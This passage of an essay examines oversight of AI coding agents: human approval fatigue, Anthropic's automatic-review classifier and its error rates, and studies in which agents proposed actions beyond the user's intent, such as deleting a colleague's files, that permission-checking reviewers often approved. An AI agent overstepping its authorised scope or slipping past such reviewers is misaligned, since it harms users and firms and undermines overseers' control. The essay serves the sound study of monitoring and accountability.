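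Mitchell and colleagues warn that all this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results for performance reviews. They suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Their suggestion also seems right because a firm that disciplines people one at a time may never notice a faulty screen. If most employees miss the same error in a test, the screen is probably at fault.

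### Replacing approvals with automatic review

If people approve nearly everything, software may review an agent's actions better than they do. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would use automatic review by default from the following week. A classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. If it blocks one, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. Plans for large companies were to get the new default later, and in October Anthropic said it would extend it to most of its Claude apps.

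In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The company's comparison of flagged sessions from real use is more relevant to firms. The sessions came from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data, and a model graded each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how serious the harm was, from 0 for a reversible change to the user's own workspace, through 7 for something like deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

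Harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automatic review. Anthropic reports that automatic review did better at every level of severity.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 automatic ones. About six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would then be seriously harmful, so manual approval would look slightly safer. If the systems flagged both at the same rate, automatic review would be much safer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

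The manual group probably also includes many actions that nobody approved individually. Many users had told Claude Code to run certain commands without asking, and automatic review ignores the broadest of these permissions. The comparison is therefore with manual approval as people had set it up, which is useful but may understate how well a user who reads every request would do. Automatic sessions, however, can run for longer and so have more opportunities to go wrong, which would make the classifier look worse than it is. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but a trial that randomly assigned users to a setting would be much better evidence.

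Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same product, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

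Anthropic does not recommend automatic review for everything. In its earlier account, the company acknowledged that automatic review may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks each action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment in which people caught so little, because those testers were answering a stream of requests about code that wasn't theirs. An engineer who gets two requests a day about a system they are responsible for has more time and a better reason to read them.

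### Software cannot enforce a limit that nobody set

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give more reason for scepticism in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approved.

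The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to allow, and blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions. Stronger models did not reliably help. In Claude Code, a stronger model approved far fewer of the excessive actions, but only because it refused to give a full judgement and the product treats a refusal as a block.

The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, such as one that let the agent delete only the user's own files, the reviewers approved 8–26% of those 132 actions, down from 67–92%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules included, none proposed an action that went too far in 384 attempts.

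These results need not conflict with Anthropic's 89%, because the commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous, while deleting old files is harmful only if they belong to someone else. Yang and colleagues wrote their rules from the test's answer key, so they knew exactly which limits were missing, whereas a firm has to think of them in advance. They also did not test people, who might have done better, since the user presumably knew whose files they meant.

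Hossain and colleagues found something similar with their monitoring software. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on several steps when it could compare an action with the user's written restrictions, but only 30 when it could not. When the software blocked actions automatically, the number of unsafe results in one agent's 120 test runs fell from 52 to six, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100.

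Software seems better than people at applying a limit to thousands of actions, because people get bored, but people are still needed to set the limit.

### Are a person and an AI better together?

Checking every action with both a classifier and a person may work less well than using only the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

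Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when they were worse. A likely reason is that people who are better at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. This suggests a firm shouldn't let an employee overrule a classifier that is more accurate than they are, unless the employee has information the classifier lacks.

The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues included were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's agents, and measured how well people did a task, not whether they stopped a harmful action. A second check that can only block actions also differs from a person who can change the answer in either direction, because it can't let through anything the classifier blocked. It can still waste time and stop legitimate work. The 2025 follow-up, *Fostering human learning*, argues that researchers have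 paid too little attention to how people learn to work with AI, and that more attention might improve performance. If so, the average describes how well people and AI have worked together in experiments, not the best they could do.

### Who answers when software approves?

Under automatic review, the logistics firm might have no record of an employee clicking "approve". An agent would propose deleting the customer's file, a classifier would allow it, and the connector would carry it out. The firm would still owe its customer the $100,000, but a manager who wanted someone to explain the decision would have to look to people involved earlier in the process.

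One answer is to hold people accountable for how an agent is set up and overseen instead of for each action it takes. People decide what the agent may do and choose the software that reviews it, and someone should audit the results. They can do this work without hurrying and with the facts in front of them. A manager who spends a day deciding which records an agent may delete is much more likely to have knowledge, time and authority, the usual conditions for fair blame, than an employee who gets 960 requests. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that human effort also has the most effect at this stage, since a single sentence about whose files the agent could delete prevented most of the wrong approvals.

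Blycha and colleagues propose a similar design, in which the document that sets an agent's powers also sets how often the agent should ask a person for approval. If too many requests arrive, the firm must narrow what the agent may do or add a second approver. A named person is still responsible for each approval, so the firm can tell who approved something without thinking. They acknowledge that their design cannot ensure that the person judges well. Recording thoughtless approvals is useful only if somebody then reduces the workload or improves the screen.

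People can reasonably object to moving accountability away from the individual action. If an agent rejects a driver's application, the driver may want a person to have considered it, not only to have set the rules for thousands of applications. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the EU's AI Act will require people who can overrule the system, so a firm that relied on a classifier alone would probably break the law. Audits can also show that a classifier misses too many wrong deletions, but by then the customer's records may be gone.

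Managers can become complacent too. A manager who accepts the vendor's default settings because the vendor says they are safe approves every action those settings allow without checking them. The reviewing software is also not always independent of the agent. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model to propose actions and to judge them. If that model treats "no invoice for a year" as meaning "inactive", a second copy may well do the same.

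Finally, users may not have chosen automatic review at all, since many never change a vendor's default setting. The vendor should then be accountable for more of the result, because it knows how often its classifier fails and decided that this was acceptable for people who had not asked for it. It should at least publish how often the classifier misses actions it should block, and blocks actions it should allow, for different kinds of work. The logistics firm could not learn much about the risk of deleting customer records from an overall figure for programmers.

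On balance, the case for moving accountability is strong for frequent, reversible actions, where individual approval has little value. It is weaker for the few decisions that are permanent or greatly affect someone's life, and the firm should pay for a person with enough time to make those. Either way, a named manager should be able to produce the limits they set, the results of the latest planted errors and the date when someone last checked the classifier on the firm's own data. It would be fair to question a manager who had never asked how the agents would treat customers who order every two years, but much less reasonable to question an employee who had thirty seconds to answer.
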